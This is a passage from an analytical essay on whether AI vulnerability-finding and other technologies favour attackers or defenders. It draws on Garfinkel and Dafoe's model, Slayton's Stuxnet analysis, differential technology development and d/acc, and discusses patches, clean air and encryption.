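The following table applies the formula to an invented system with 10 flaws, where both sides spend the same amount. The only change in the last column is that defenders repair just half of the flaws they find.

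| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use | If defenders repair only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 | 4.55 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call "gap exploitation". Beyond the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker mostly finds the same ones, which they call "defensive saturation". A tool that finds flaws could therefore favour attackers one year and defenders a few years later, without any change in how it works.

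The left side of the table also helps explain an old disagreement among security researchers. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so finding and fixing it does little to disarm them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds when both sides search only a little, but not once they search a lot.

In the last column, where defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the attacker's supply of usable flaws keeps growing all the way down the table. In this version of the model, extra effort on both sides starts to help the defender only if defenders fix more than half. A well-staffed project such as Firefox could probably manage that, but for software that nobody maintains, better searching mainly gives attackers more flaws to exploit.

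Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, companies add new code all the time, which hurts defenders, because they have to find flaws faster than programmers create them to reach the bottom of the table. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The security firm's finding hints at this. Between them, other frontier models had found five in six of the bugs that Mythos 5.2 discovered. That is a large overlap, although a defender who used only one of those other models would have found fewer.

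Some contests may never reach saturation. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defence, each interceptor has some chance of missing. If interceptors hit 80% of the time and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, about 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. When both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at every level of spending, because the defender can't build a complete barrier of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so we can't assume that biology follows the pattern for software.

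### Why skill and organisation matter

A model that measures effort in identical units leaves out who is making the effort. Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, thinks this is the main factor. She argues that the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace depends on how well each side manages complicated technology and how complicated its goals are. Attackers often seem to have the advantage because their goals are simple, such as copying files, and because the defenders are badly managed.

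Well-run organisations can shift the balance towards defence by checking software for common errors before releasing it, scanning continually for flaws, and installing updates promptly. They also have complete access to their own systems, which an attacker usually lacks. If two hospitals used the same AI model to search the same software for flaws, one could become safer because it has staff to act on the findings, while the other could become more exposed because it leaves the flaws unfixed and keeps a list of them that an intruder could read.

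Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. The worm set back Iran's programme by less than three months. Breaking into the computers was easier than damaging the centrifuges, which required knowing exactly how the plant ran. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down.

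The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserved study because other states want to carry out similar operations. That justifies studying it but doesn't make it representative. Her figures are also order-of-magnitude estimates, made long before AI models could search code by themselves. She found that skilled labour dominated the costs on both sides, and these models now make that labour cheaper. They will probably save an attacker less on acquiring the unwritten knowledge an attack requires.

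Slayton also thinks cost alone is a poor measure. She estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to care whether an attack cost $50 million or $500 million. She concludes that the balance between offence and defence exists only between particular opponents with particular goals. If she is right, no one can say in general whether a model favours defence, but it might be possible to say whether it helps a particular water company against criminals who want a ransom.

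Researchers disagree about whether AI favours cyber offence or defence. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from AI automation because cyber offence requires creative deception. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars appear to lean toward the view that cyberspace favours offence, but have reached no consensus. It collects arguments about how AI could shift the balance each way and doesn't try to predict the result.

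### The case for defensive technologies

The argument so far suggests that almost anything can be offensive in the wrong hands or at the wrong moment. Some writers think this conclusion is premature. They hold that certain technologies favour defence whoever has them, and that people should develop those first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea, differential technological development, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Building on it, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed in *Differential technology development* (2022) that research funders and regulators delay technologies that increase a risk and advance those that reduce it. The 2024 journal version of the paper is titled *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

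Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the fullest version of the argument, starting from the observation that bans don't fully stop a technology from spreading. Governments have had some success restricting technologies that need large, visible facilities, such as nuclear weapons, but much less with anything cheap, portable and widely wanted. If research continues, someone will probably develop most of the important technologies eventually, but the order in which they arrive depends partly on chance and choice. For example, Europeans didn't have to cross the Atlantic before anyone had vaccines, and Sandberg thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

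Sandberg sorts the technologies worth speeding up by how they reduce risk. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as when the United States fitted nuclear weapons with locks that require a code. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing the dangerous thing. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as when solar power replaces coal.

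If any one of ten laboratories can release something dangerous, the most careless of them decides for everyone. With a protective technology, having many independent decision-makers is an advantage. If each of ten funders has only a 20% chance of recognising a good project and they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related case in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin calls the programme "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. Buterin wants faster technological progress in general, while deliberately favouring tools that make it easier to protect people than to attack or dominate them. The essay covers physical resilience, protection from disease, computer security and ways for people to judge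 information. Buterin also stresses that protection shouldn't depend on a central authority deciding who the good people are. This is attractive to an AI developer, who can offer a capability to everyone without identity checks if it really does favour defence whoever has it.

Someone still has to identify these technologies in advance, and Sandberg acknowledges that people have done this badly. Hiram Maxim thought the machine gun he invented would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it when designing the stealth bomber. The censors had much the same job as a safety classifier, and they misjudged the work despite having expert knowledge and plenty of time.

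Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when a technology's danger comes from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that people can "sometimes" foresee the effects and change the timing, which seems about right.

Another criticism is that protection isn't neutral. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the technologies people call defensive mostly preserve the status quo, which suits people who are content with it more than people who are suffering under it. The essay also repeats the shield problem, that a country with better bunkers might want to start more wars.

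### Clean air, patches and encryption

Clean indoor air comes closest to the purely defensive technology that advocates want. Better ventilation and filters remove germs from a room whether they came from a coughing child or a weapon, and nobody has to recognise the threat first. The equipment stays in the building, so it counts as defensive under Jervis's mobility test. It also does well on his comparison with an unarmed opponent, because people would want cleaner air even if nobody planned an attack.

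The bunker objection has some force here too, because someone planning to release a pathogen could first install good filters at home. But those filters give the attacker little advantage if schools, offices and stations also have clean air, since a release would then infect fewer people. Wide distribution therefore matters as much as the technology. An AI model can help almost anyone design better ventilation without asking who they are, although a survey of where a particular building's protection is weakest would need more care.

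Software patches are harder to classify. Installing a patch protects the user and threatens nobody, but publishing one gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, which can increase the danger for people who haven't installed it yet. The defensive technology is the whole system that delivers and installs the patch quickly. Faster installation would also move defenders toward the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, where extra searching helps them.

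Even automatic updates can carry an attack. In 2017 attackers spread the NotPetya malware through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, causing billions of dollars of damage worldwide. One of Sandberg's conditions for a good protective technology is that people can make the technology itself safe, and update systems clearly need that work. I would still call fast patching defensive on balance, because it closes many flaws every month and attackers seldom take over an update system. But that judgement depends on the security of the companies that send the updates.

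Encryption is the hardest of the three. Sandberg lists it among the technologies whose overall effect people still dispute, yet also calls new quantum-resistant encryption a clear example of differential development. These views are compatible. Nearly everyone wants to stop a thief with a quantum computer from reading their bank records, but people disagree about whether encryption should also keep out police with a warrant, whether they are ordinary police or secret police. Better mathematics won't settle that disagreement, because it is about whose safety counts.

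Encryption can also protect people or harm them, depending on who uses it. A hospital can encrypt its patients' records to keep thieves from reading them, and a ransomware gang can encrypt the same records to lock the hospital out. The operations are nearly identical. They differ in who owns the files and who holds the key, and a model helping with the code may have no information about either.

This doesn't make restricting encryption a good idea. Sandberg says the portability of computer code and growing trade over the internet largely defeated the US export controls of the 1990s. By then, refusing to supply encryption protected very few people, and a bank that couldn't encrypt its records would have been badly exposed. A developer can therefore have good reasons to help with encryption without believing it is purely defensive.

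### Judgements that survive

Simon's answer to Madariaga still seems right. Installing a patch is clearly defensive, and locking a hospital's files for ransom is clearly offensive. Difficult cases don't excuse mistakes on clear ones, such as sending the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. A developer can fairly expect a filter to get the clear cases right even if people don't yet agree about penetration testing.

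Comparative judgements are more reliable than absolute ones. An expert who can't decide whether a demonstration of a flaw is offensive may still see that it would help an attacker more than another demonstration would. Similarly, the interwar negotiators couldn't define an offensive weapon, but most agreed that heavy tanks and large mobile artillery would be especially useful to an aggressor.

Lynn-Jones suggests a way to make such comparisons. Each year an army would give a defending force a fixed budget and let an attacking force spend more and more until it won, say, 70% or 90% of the time. The change in the attacker's budget from one year to the next would show whether new technology had helped attackers or defenders. Researchers could adapt this for AI by having teams attack and defend copies of the same network, with and without a new model, and recording which side improved more.

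Slayton gives reasons for caution about exercises like this. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organiser said that nobody recorded this, because it would distract the participants, and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data. Using AI agents would solve the recording problem, since software can log every step they take, but the exercise would still be artificial. It can't easily reproduce, for example, an understaffed hospital that takes six weeks to install an update.

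When a capability is neither clearly defensive nor clearly offensive, judgements about it hold up best if they specify a user and a date. "This company may search its own code with this model until the end of the year" is narrow enough to check, while "finding flaws is defensive" is too broad to be true or false. The developer can change the permission if a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime or the company stops fixing the flaws in its code.

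This is more work than keeping a permanent list, and much of it falls on users, who have to prove things about themselves repeatedly. The approach also doesn't help when people disagree about whose safety counts, as they may with police cameras.
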